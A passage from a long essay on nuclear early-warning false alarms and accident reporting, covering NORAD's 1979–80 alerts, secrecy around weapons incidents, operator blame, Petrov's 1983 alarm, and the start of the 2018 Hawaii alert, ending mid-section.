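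The precautions helped. For the second test, NORAD had notified everyone 72 hours in advance, put a general in charge and opened a voice line between the command posts. People recognized both errors quickly, and no forces moved. But test data had twice entered the warning system as if it were real in two days, by two routes that the November safeguards did not block. Perry sent an assistant secretary, Gerald Dinneen, to NORAD to recommend further action.

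Hartinger signed his letter on 14 March, a week after these memos. In it, he assured the chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. That was true of the November failure in a narrow sense, but the general problem of keeping simulated attacks separate from real warnings remained.

### Twos in place of zeros

The June alerts had a different cause. In Hart and Goldwater's account of the first, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, and more 18 seconds later. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the screens showed nothing. The SAC controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start their engines, because standing instructions required this on any indication of attack. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon SAC's display showed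 land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts saw different attacks. Even so, the procedures kept aircraft moving. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered routine precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. It stayed in the air for several hours. According to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the president's airborne command post also taxied into position for takeoff before a Pentagon officer told the crew to hold.

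The false numbers came from a test message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer assembled the message, and one of its chips, reported to cost 46 cents, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A field that should have read 000 might read 002 or 200.

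The error got through because several checks were missing. The chip was downstream of the computers that analysed the warning data, so NORAD's own screens stayed correct. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, and no program compared them with the data they were supposed to carry. SAC's controller had to alert the crews before comparing the warning with the sensors. The message format added to the danger because a corrupted line check looked exactly like a report of an attack.

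After the first alert, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command post kept a secure voice link open during a review of the system so that officers could override false computer data. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, but the system was still connected to SAC, whose crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says that this time officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference. The voice link may have helped prevent that escalation, but it did not stop the crews from going to their aircraft.

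Engineers did better with this failure than with November's, and NORAD probably found the right chip, but it never learned why the chip failed. Ford Aerospace, the contractor that analysed the failures, concluded that the chip was the cause. Its pins were tarnished, but four separate analyses ruled out tarnish as the reason it failed. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark. The National Security Archive sees a conflict between this and the successful reproduction of the failure on 6 June. Both may be true, because an intermittent fault can recur in a working system and then disappear once engineers move the part to a test bench.

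### The telephone call to Brzezinski

Sources give different dates for the most famous story about these alerts. In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

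June seems more likely. That alert began at 2:26 in the morning, and in a note later published by the National Security Archive, Odom says he monitored the conference call that night and found it eerie. A chip that turned zeros into 2s might also produce the figure 2,200, though not 250. But Gates was retelling Brzezinski's account, and *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), a memo to Carter just after the June alert, doesn't mention Brzezinski being woken. The story may combine events from more than one night, possibly including Odom's four o'clock call in October.

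If Brzezinski's call came in June, the officials who told reporters in November that nobody had notified top leaders may have been telling the truth. Carter's complaint that he should have heard immediately also fits a June date. Gates, a former head of the CIA, was still repeating the tape story sixteen years after NORAD's investigators had failed to establish a cause.

### What NORAD corrected

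NORAD did much more than replace a chip in response to the June alerts. The main changes appear in the reports by Hart and Goldwater and by GAO.

| Weakness | Correction |
|---|---|
| The line check looked like an attack warning | NORAD replaced it with a message that carried no missile numbers |
| Nothing checked outgoing messages | New programs traced each message from input to transmission |
| NORAD could not see what others received | A new display showed outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded when a real warning went out |
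| SAC alerted crews on any indication | Under most conditions, the duty officer first compared NORAD's data with the sensors |
| Software tests ran on the live system | NORAD built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs |

The first four of these corrections would catch a false number regardless of which part had produced it. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, which gives each message a value calculated from its contents. If a fault later changes the message, the value no longer matches. The Air Force Communications Command inspected more than 3,000 wires and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation.

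The test facility dealt with the likely root cause of the November alert. Officials had turned down NORAD's earlier request, but after the danger became public, they approved the $16 million facility in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. It opened on 29 September 1980, too late for the June tests.

NORAD noticed all of these alerts quickly, partly because each one appeared on a screen, but it was weaker at keeping records. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, an increase from about four a day to twelve. Conferences about possible threats also became more frequent, with 78 in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. The senators didn't explain either increase, and some of it may reflect changes to the sensors, which also led to routine conferences. NORAD at least had these figures to study, but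 it had not been recording one kind of fault, false data from its own equipment, which caused the June alerts.

The investigations were serious, but Odom doubted that the commands should run them. In a June 1980 memo, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". His motives were partly political, as he suggested James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, as chairman and noted that the job would keep Schlesinger out of public debate that summer. Perry led a panel of experts instead, and the outside scrutiny came from Congress.

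### The computers and their management

The 427M system itself had deeper problems. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs required NORAD to use the standard computers of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which linked military headquarters. NORAD protested that these computers were inadequate. They were not designed to process a continuous stream of data in real time, and GAO found that their limited capacity had forced NORAD to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements. Making the standard software work in real time cost almost $3 million a year, nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources.

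Management was also divided. Eight contractors worked under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. An independent review in 1977 recommended a single contracting manager, but the Air Force division in charge of development rejected the idea. The 427M was due in 1976, but by 1981 the date had slipped to November of that year. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) says that the auditors had warned the Air Force of these problems, but that the Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, a few weeks before the Mount Hebo alert.

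The two congressional inquiries disagreed about procurement. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and they wanted an exemption. GAO found no link between the rules and the delays. Buying the 427M had taken the normal 34 months, but putting it into operation was on course to take 121 months instead of the usual 30. This is fairly strong evidence that the procurement law was not to blame, although the auditors were short of time and relied heavily on NORAD's documents.

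Neither inquiry showed that poor computers directly caused the false warnings, which GAO blamed on procedural errors and the lack of checks on outgoing messages. But the computers probably contributed indirectly. The 427M was late and had no separate test computer, so NORAD was still developing it on the equipment it used to watch for missiles. Responsibility for the warning system was also split among four Air Force commands. Hart and Goldwater found this disturbing, though they saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June alerts.

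After the false warnings, NORAD took charge of all its computer contracts, and in August 1981 the Joint Chiefs released the warning system from the requirement to use standard computers. But in 1985 the head of GAO testified that the old computers were still running (Bowsher, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). The Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987 and now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. NORAD's computers also processed data differently from those at the other command posts, so the same sensor data could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had identified these differences in 1980, and about half of them remained. By July 1989, after almost eight years of work, no phase of the five modernization programs was in operation (GAO, *Attack Warning*, 1989).

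Bowsher also testified that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alerts but that "false events have not stopped". Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile officer, wrote in the early 1990s that later failures did not lead to alert measures. If he was right, NORAD and SAC had learned to avoid putting forces on alert in response to false data, even though they could not keep such data out of the system.

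### Human safeguards, or luck and complacency?

In the memo that Odom passed on, Brown admitted real concern about the errors behind the November 1979 false alarm but called the warning system "fundamentally sound", because people had caught the computer's mistake before anyone acted dangerously. Hart and Goldwater said much the same about the June 1980 alarms. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the alarms were even useful because they showed Moscow how fast American forces could respond (*False Alarms Show Soviets U.S. Is Alert, Gen. Jones Says*, Stars and Stripes, 1980).

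In private, Brown was less comfortable after the June alerts. On 7 June he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. Six days later he sent the president a memo, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), as background for answering questions about the alerts. In it, as quoted by *Time*, he gave an assurance that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. This memo was meant to help Carter reassure others, which may explain the change of tone. In July Brown warned again that an unrelated malfunction might some day cause another false alert.

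In November 1979, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency about handling them". Scott Sagan later argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argued that officials blamed chips and tapes to avoid admitting organizational failings.

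A false alert was unlikely to coincide with a missile test. Brown's June memo mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. If each one occupied the warning system for half an hour, a false alert at a random moment would have had about a one in 300 chance of overlapping with one, and most tests were easy to dismiss. But a real launch could still set forces in motion. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that during the March 1980 alert, SAC changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post began to roll. In a crisis, the Soviet Union might also have been moving forces or testing more often, and officers would have had more reason to believe what they saw.

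The officers were able to reject the alerts because they had independent sensors to consult and knew how to use them, not simply because they were lucky. But November and June were relatively easy cases, because the sensors were right and only the processed data were wrong. In October the sensor itself was at fault, and the duty officer had to rely on the absence of confirmation from a second radar. Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger, a real attack that began with stray or erroneous signals. They saw "an air of confusion" after officers had rejected the June data, and wondered whether the same people could have dealt with such an attack.

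American officers also could not control how the alerts looked from Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the State Department replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". After the June alerts, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might see American bombers preparing for takeoff and begin preparations of their own. A Pentagon official could say only that he or she hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

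## How do secrecy and self-protection keep incidents from being reported?

The NORAD alerts of 1979 and 1980 were hard to hide because they appeared at several command posts at once, aircraft took off, and newspapers reported the first one within days. Most anomalies have far fewer witnesses, often only the crew who would be blamed. Whether they report the event depends largely on what they expect to happen to them. Even if they do, only people with permission to read the record can learn from it.

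### Punishment and perfect scores

A person who reports a fault may suffer for it immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. Eric Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear weapons accidents, said in Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) that the technician who used the wrong tool, or the man who made a mistake in the silo, had repeatedly been punished severely while the leadership had not. Being right does not always protect people either. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed the satellite alarm of 1983, later said that his superiors reprimanded him over an incomplete log.

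*Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) records two stories that Schlosser heard from weapons scientists, of the kind that crews rarely wrote down. At an air base in Florida, technicians accidentally charged a bomb's X-unit, the device that fires its detonators, and were terrified that the bomb would go off. In 1960, the physicist Harold Agnew watched handlers at a NATO base pull out a bomb's arming wires as they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. Anecdotes like these can't show how common such events were, and when Drollette asked for the real number of accidents, Schlosser could only answer "a lot".

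An honest record can also hurt commanders. *Critical Deficiency Seen in Air Force Nuclear Missile Security* (Mladenka and Wilson, 2014) relayed an Associated Press report that a missile wing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana failed an inspection in the summer of 2013 because its guards took too long to recapture a silo in a drill. The strict grading exposed a weakness, but it also gave people a reason to hide others. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on their monthly tests. The pass mark was 90 percent, but the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, said the officers had felt driven to score 100 because commanders used the results to decide promotions. Because of the cheating, commanders could no longer tell from the scores what their crews did not know.

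### What four levels of command can lose

Reports can also be lost on their way up the chain of command. Suppose crews report 100 anomalies in a year, and each report must pass through four levels of command, where officers decide whether to send it on. If every level passes on 80 percent, about 41 reports reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41), compared with about 6 if every level passes on half. These numbers are invented to show how quickly losses multiply.

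Senior officers who received six reports could not easily tell whether crews had noticed six anomalies or a hundred. They would also miss patterns. Suppose that ten of the hundred anomalies came from one recurring fault, and that senior officers would need at least two reports of it to see that it was recurring. Their chance of receiving two or more is about 96 percent if each level passes on 80 percent of reports, but only about one in eight if each level passes on half. A direct line from the crews to the top that also lost half the reports would deliver 50 instead of 6.

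In practice, officers are more likely to report serious events than minor ones, and rules such as the 24-hour deadline for reporting a Bent Spear leave them less discretion. The example is therefore probably too pessimistic about serious events. But these events are often embarrassing too, which may make officers less willing to report them.

### Engineers outside the compartment

Even a full report may not reach the people who could use it. During the Cold War, the US government divided secret information into compartments so that a spy in one office could learn little about the others. Schlosser told Nextgov that this was also very effective at keeping one part of the system from knowing what another was doing. In the 1950s, weapons laboratory designers did not know that the military was taking bombs out of bunkers and loading them onto aircraft to wait on alert. Nobody had consulted them,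 although a bomb on a moving aircraft faces different dangers from one in storage.

News of accidents did not always reach the engineers responsible for weapon safety. Schlosser obtained a 225-page Pentagon report on accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, who had been the leading safety engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, had never seen the report until Schlosser showed it to them. Sandia engineers the safety devices in American nuclear weapons, yet many of the events were new to them. The Pentagon had considered hundreds of these events too minor to mention to Sandia's safety staff. In one, corrosion set off explosive bolts that blew the warhead off a Jupiter missile. In another, a short circuit made smoke pour from the warhead of a Nike missile.

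The engineers needed such reports to estimate risk. According to Schlosser's book, when Stevens took over Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968, he read the accident reports he could get and found that 23 weapons had been directly in a fire without detonating. Even if each weapon had had a 12 percent chance of detonating, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that none did. For years Sandia had put the odds of an accidental detonation at one in a million. No plausible number of accident reports could have confirmed that figure, but engineers could have used details of what fire and lightning had done to particular weapons to decide where to look for flaws.

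### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand?

The public has had a list of far fewer nuclear weapons accidents than Schlosser's internal sources recorded. In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its warhead about 200 yards. The explosion prompted the Pentagon to prepare summaries of 32 accidents, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday narrative summaries of accidents involving nuclear weapons* (2013).

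| Source | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's published list | 1950 to 1980 | 32 | Serious accidents |
| Internal Pentagon report | July 1957 to March 1967 | About 1,000 | Accidents and incidents, some of them trivial |
| Study for Sandia, 1970 | 1950 to March 1968 | At least 1,200 | Weapons involved in "significant" accidents and incidents |

The gap alone is not evidence of concealment, because the longer lists have lower thresholds and the Sandia study counted weapons, several of which might have been in the same crash. Better evidence is that the Pentagon left out at least one event that met its own definition of an accident. In January 1961, at the Lakenheath air base in England, a pilot starting the engines of an F-100D fighter accidentally dropped its fuel tanks, which burst and caught fire. The flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft before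 firefighters put them out.

A fire involving a nuclear weapon is a Broken Arrow, but the list of Broken Arrows omits this one, even though 16 of the 32 accidents on it could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear material in it. Schlosser told Drollette that both governments denied the fire had happened. He thinks accidents abroad were easier to hide, but that can't have been true of Palomares, where the bombs fell around a Spanish village.

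Secrecy has also left room for inaccurate accounts of accidents. Arms Control Wonk (2011) described what seems to be the Lakenheath fire as a bomber crashing during takeoff. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein complained that alarmist accounts generally exaggerate the danger that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion, while official accounts usually dismiss it. He wrote that even people with security clearances sometimes disagree about whether a weapon was armed.

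### What the official histories left out

Reassuring accounts can mislead insiders as well as the public, because officers who arrive later learn from them. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes an official Cold War narrative, meant for the public, in which American and Soviet leaders kept firm control of their nuclear forces. After the Damascus explosion, the Air Force secretary called the Titan "a perfectly safe system to operate" (quoted in Sagan's *On the Brink*, The American Scholar). Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes crashes of nuclear-armed B-52s that official histories later omitted.

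Sagan also found archival records of episodes from the Cuban missile crisis that official reports had left out. Several false warnings during the crisis remained "virtually unknown for many years", according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Connor reported one of them in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* shortly before Sagan's book came out. On 28 October 1962, NORAD received word that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack, but no one discovered this until the expected explosion failed to occur.

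In the Tampa incident, a simulated attack was mistaken for a real one 17 years before NORAD's alert of November 1979. The equipment was different, and a better memory of Tampa might not have prevented the later failure. But the officials who turned down NORAD's request for a separate test computer might have found it harder to refuse if the request had opened with the Tampa incident.

Another episode probably went unreported because nobody saw it as an incident. SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of ten intercontinental missiles that it had set aside for tests over the Pacific. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), which quotes Sagan's account, says that the tenth was ready for its test when American forces went on higher alert. SAC launched it from Vandenberg, California, on schedule, as a routine test. Sagan concluded that nobody responsible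 had considered how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence if it had learned of the warheads on the other nine.

Officers at Malmstrom rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately, without authorization from Washington. Sagan told a conference that someone altered the evidence during an investigation after the crisis to keep higher authorities from finding out. If so, the investigation misinformed commanders about who could launch the missiles.

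### The missile that reviewers did not hear about

Outside reviewers can often ask only about problems they know exist. Schlosser told Nextgov that Congress went for years without hearing about safety problems with American nuclear weapons. Peurifoy made real progress only after he was able to speak to Senator John Glenn, who happened to visit Sandia in April 1989.

In 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an independent review of the whole nuclear force after press reports about its troubles. The experts looked at training, equipment, morale and leadership, and reported on 2 June. Nobody told them about an accident that had happened just over two weeks earlier. On the evening of 16 May, a Minuteman III missile in a silo near Peetz, Colorado, stopped working during a diagnostic test. The next morning, three airmen looking for the fault did $1.8 million of damage to the missile. CBS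 News' *Air Force withheld nuclear "mishap" from Pentagon team* says that the Air Force gave its first substantive description of the accident only after the Associated Press had asked about it for more than a year.

A spokesman explained that the accident was still under investigation when the review teams visited the missile bases. The case is less damning than it first appears because the experts had only about two weeks left. But even without the investigation's findings, if they had known about the accident, they could have asked whether the training problems they were studying had contributed to it.

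A summary of the accident board's report said that the team chief lacked the proficiency to foresee the consequences of his actions, but Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, said that he was properly trained for the task. The full report might resolve this discrepancy, but the Air Force classified it, although its policy requires it to publish accident board reports. The Air Force also declined to say whether it had classed the event as a Bent Spear.

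Learning seems to have gone better inside the Air Force. Global Strike Command strengthened its technical guidance, changed its training and told the other missile wings about the conditions that led to the accident. Pentagon leaders and members of Congress eventually received briefings. The experts missed the accident even though Hagel had asked them to look for problems beyond any one crew.

### Faslane and Coulport

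Britain bases its nuclear-armed Trident submarines at Faslane, on the west coast of Scotland, and stores their warheads at nearby Coulport. Staff at both sites file reports of nuclear safety events, which the Ministry of Defence (MoD) grades by severity. *Rise in nuclear incidents that could leak radioactivity*, an article by the Scottish investigative news outlet The Ferret, gives the number of reported events.

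| Category | Meaning | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Actual or high potential for a radioactive release to the environment above safety limits | 0 | 0 |
| B | The same below those limits, or contained in a building or submarine | 1 | 4 |
| C | Moderate potential for a future release, or an actual release too small to detect | 6 | 38 |
| D | Low potential for release, but possibly part of an adverse trend | 50 | 94 |
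| Below scale | Of safety interest or concern | 101 | 39 |

Events in categories A to D more than doubled, from 57 to 136, but below-scale reports fell, so the total rose by only 11 percent, from 158 to 175. Serious events may have become more common, or staff may have begun to grade similar events more severely. A high count can also reflect honest reporting, and the MoD says it collects the reports to support a safety culture that "learns from experience".

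Outsiders can't choose between these explanations, because the MoD no longer describes the events. A category A event occurred at Faslane in early 2025. Allison (2025), in *Category A nuclear incident confirmed at Faslane earlier this year*, reported that the defence secretary considered it of "low safety significance", which is surprising for an event in the most serious category. UK Defence Journal's *MoD releases nuclear safety data for Scottish sub base* reported that another minister said that October that none of the events had harmed anyone's health or had any radiological impact on the environment.

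The MoD used to be more open. In 2018 it gave outline accounts of some serious incidents at Faslane, according to *Trident problems hidden in 'more volatile world'* (Edwards, 2026). It now argues that a more dangerous world calls for more secrecy. In February 2026 the UK's information commissioner accepted the MoD's refusal to describe six later events, but found that it had answered the request too late (Information Commissioner's Office, *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)*, 2026).

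A Scottish case gave the public a rare chance to compare withheld files with the reasons for withholding them. In 2019, The Ferret first asked the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) for files on radioactive problems at the two sites. SEPA consulted the MoD and withheld most of them on security grounds. In June 2025, the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Decision 148/2025* (2025) ordered SEPA to release the majority, finding no threat "to anything other than reputations". It let SEPA withhold building names, specific locations and some working practices, which could help an attacker.

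The Ferret's *Loch polluted by radioactive waste from nuclear bomb plant* describes from the files how a pipe coupling failed at Coulport in August 2019 and flooded a building where staff had worked for decades with tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. Contaminated water drained into Loch Long. The contamination was very low, but staff did not sample the water until the next day, when most of it had gone. They did not discover that it was radioactive until ten days later. The Royal Navy promised 23 corrective actions in 2020. Two more pipes burst in 2021, and an inspection in 2022 found that many of the actions were late.

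SEPA's inspectors knew about these delays but could not compel the navy to act, because the MoD is exempt from civilian law on radioactive substances. The civil nuclear regulator, ONR, has only a limited role because the MoD's own regulator authorizes the site. ONR's *HM Naval Base Clyde* (2026) records that its inspector did not inspect the site in the second half of 2025. Publicity was one of the few ways to put pressure on the navy from outside, and secrecy prevented it for six years.

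The navy fought to keep the files closed. The Ferret's *Navy made legal threats to try and keep nuclear pollution secret* reports 130 emails and five meetings with SEPA over nine working days. The MoD called its intervention legitimate. The Scottish commissioner accepted a few minor redactions and said he felt under no pressure. SEPA says the navy has since made "substantial improvements" to maintenance, and it told the BBC that the environmental risk from the sites' discharges was "of no regulatory concern" (BBC's *Radioactive water 'leaked into loch' from nuclear base*). The leak was therefore minor, but the files revealed a maintenance problem that continued after the navy had promised to deal with it.

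### The case for secrecy

Adversaries do look for weaknesses, and some accidents would reveal them. On 4 September 2026, a helium balloon codenamed Sunflower reportedly deflated and crashed during a test over Yorkshire. It was meant to lift a 1,500-metre antenna through which the British government could order Trident submarines to fire after an attack on the country. If Britain has no replacement, an enemy would want to know how long the gap will last. The MoD and the army have refused to comment. But local people had filmed the balloon coming down, and Edwards (2026), in *Ministry of Defence under pressure on Trident balloon accident*, notes that the official silence encouraged speculation about a Russian drone.

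Facts that are harmless separately can also be useful to an attacker when combined. SEPA argued that terrorists use "seemingly innocuous information" to find targets, and the Scottish commissioner accepted this for the building names and locations. The UK commissioner accepted a similar argument about how long submarines stay on patrol. That seems reasonable to me, because an enemy who knows the usual length of a patrol can better estimate when a submarine must return.

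The argument for secrecy is much weaker once engineers have fixed a fault or retired the equipment. Schlosser found that officials were still withholding details of weapons that had left service decades before, and he concluded that they were often protecting their agencies from embarrassment. By contrast, Hart and Goldwater published a detailed account of NORAD's badly designed line check and its corrections within months of the June 1980 alerts. The need to keep secrets from an enemy also can't explain why Sandia's safety engineers, who worked on the weapons, did not see the accident reports.

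Another argument for confidentiality is that it makes witnesses more candid. After a serious accident, the US military usually runs a safety investigation to prevent a recurrence and a separate accident investigation for legal and public purposes. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them, a protection called safety privilege. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force did not have to release such statements under the Freedom of Information Act. The promise probably produces better information about causes, because a mechanic who expects a court martial will say as little as possible, but it also makes the conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

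Safety privilege does not explain the secrecy in the 2014 missile case, however, because the Air Force withheld the accident board's report, which is the kind it normally publishes. Privilege also did not protect the three airmen, who immediately lost their certification to work on nuclear weapons and waited more than a year to get it back. Suspending them may have been a sensible precaution, but other crews could easily have seen it as a penalty. The privilege also applies only after someone has opened an investigation, so it does not protect an airman deciding whether to mention a fault that nobody else has seen. For this reason, civil aviation has reporting systems that protect the person who files the report.

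## Why do investigations so often stop at the operator?

Investigators have to decide how far back to trace the causes of an accident. Many inquiries stop at the operator, who was only the last person to touch the equipment. Other people designed it, perhaps twenty years earlier, approved it, wrote the procedures and planned the training.

Blaming the operator is quick because investigators usually know within hours who was on duty and what they did, whereas tracing a design decision can take years and depend on a contractor's old files. Blaming the operator also fits military ideas of accountability, in which a ship's captain answers for whatever happens aboard. Commanders can reprimand or remove people in uniform, but not the engineer who designed a console.

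Hindsight makes the operator look worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, including an obscure nineteenth-century war, and told some of them the outcome. Those people judged that outcome more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Investigators have the same difficulty. After an accident, the reading that mattered stands out to them, but the operator had to take in all the readings on the panel together.

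A finding of operator error also protects the people responsible for the design. If an airman caused an accident, the air force can replace the airman and keep the weapon in service. If the design caused it, someone has to pay for a new one, and the people who accepted the old one have to explain why. The finding need not be dishonest, because the operator often did make a mistake. Such explanations can last for decades. Nearly forty years after NORAD's false alarm of 1979, Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* still attributed it to a technician who inserted the wrong tape.

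### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) described how the nearest human operator tends to take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little power to prevent the failure. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the blamed operator similarly protects the reputation of the machine.

Investigations can stop at the operator even when no one is looking for a scapegoat. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research has shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly after monitoring for a long time, but certification does not cover how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system left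 to blame.

Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft, though they had enough height to recover. The official French report listed a combination of causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback they received from the aircraft. American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion. Readers of one typical story had to read far down to learn that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft.

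Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction. She expects operators to take more of the blame when an accident is public from the start and when they had some sign, however confusing, that something was wrong. The second condition applies to duty officers in a warning centre, because their job is to judge doubtful signals.

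### A dropped socket at Damascus

The Titan II explosion near Damascus, Arkansas, began on 18 September 1980, when a socket came off a 21-year-old repairman's wrench as he was removing a pressure cap. The socket fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, which held roughly 110 tonnes of fuel and oxidizer, and fuel sprayed into the silo. The local commander wanted to open the silo hatch to let the vapour out, but senior officers at SAC headquarters overruled him because they feared an explosion would then throw the warhead out of the silo.

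Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went into the complex to look for a way to stop the leak. When Livingston switched on a fan, a spark ignited the vapour. The explosion burst through the closed hatch and threw out the warhead. Livingston soon died of his injuries.

Sagan, reviewing Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, wrote that the Air Force then blamed Livingston, claiming that nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan. Kennedy strongly disputed this. Even if the Air Force was right, the fan explains only the last moments of an emergency that had already lasted hours. A better candidate for the root cause is that a falling socket could pierce the missile, so its safety depended on nobody ever dropping one. The decision at SAC headquarters may also have mattered, though the officers had a serious reason for it and nobody can be sure that opening the hatch would have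 worked.

### Petrov and the missing log entries

Stanislav Petrov's superiors interrogated him about a false missile warning even though he had correctly identified it as false. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer in his bunker south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), Petrov recalled thinking that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Ground radars had also detected nothing, although they could not yet have detected missiles still below the horizon. He decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false.

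Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out a likely cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. When the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed straight at the sun. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with the Soviet Union adding a second viewing angle the next year.

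Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Then investigators asked why he had not written everything down during the alarm. He answered that he had been holding a phone and an intercom and had no "third hand" to write with. He believed they wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the Soviet Union had rushed a flawed system into service. In 1999 he said that he was neither punished nor rewarded, but BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, based on a 2013 interview, says that he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. Both accounts may be true if he did not regard a reprimand over paperwork as a punishment for his decision. Petrov also said that if his superiors had rewarded him, they would have had to punish the people responsible for the satellites.

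Nearly all of this comes from Petrov himself, who had reason to feel badly treated. The Soviet inquiry questioned him, but programmers also rewrote the software that was supposed to filter out reflected sunlight. His superiors therefore seem to have corrected the fault while avoiding public responsibility for it.

The popular story that Petrov saved the world single-handedly also gives one person too much of the responsibility. Podvig said in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that "Nobody would've pressed the button" on the basis of that alarm. Alerts moved automatically to higher command centres, false alarms were fairly common, and officers had established procedures for checking them. He still thought Petrov's decision took courage.

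### "This is not a drill"

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received an emergency alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials first said that an employee of the state's emergency agency had pushed the wrong button, according to TheBlaze's *Remember the false missile alert in Hawaii?* (2018). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated and reached a different conclusion.

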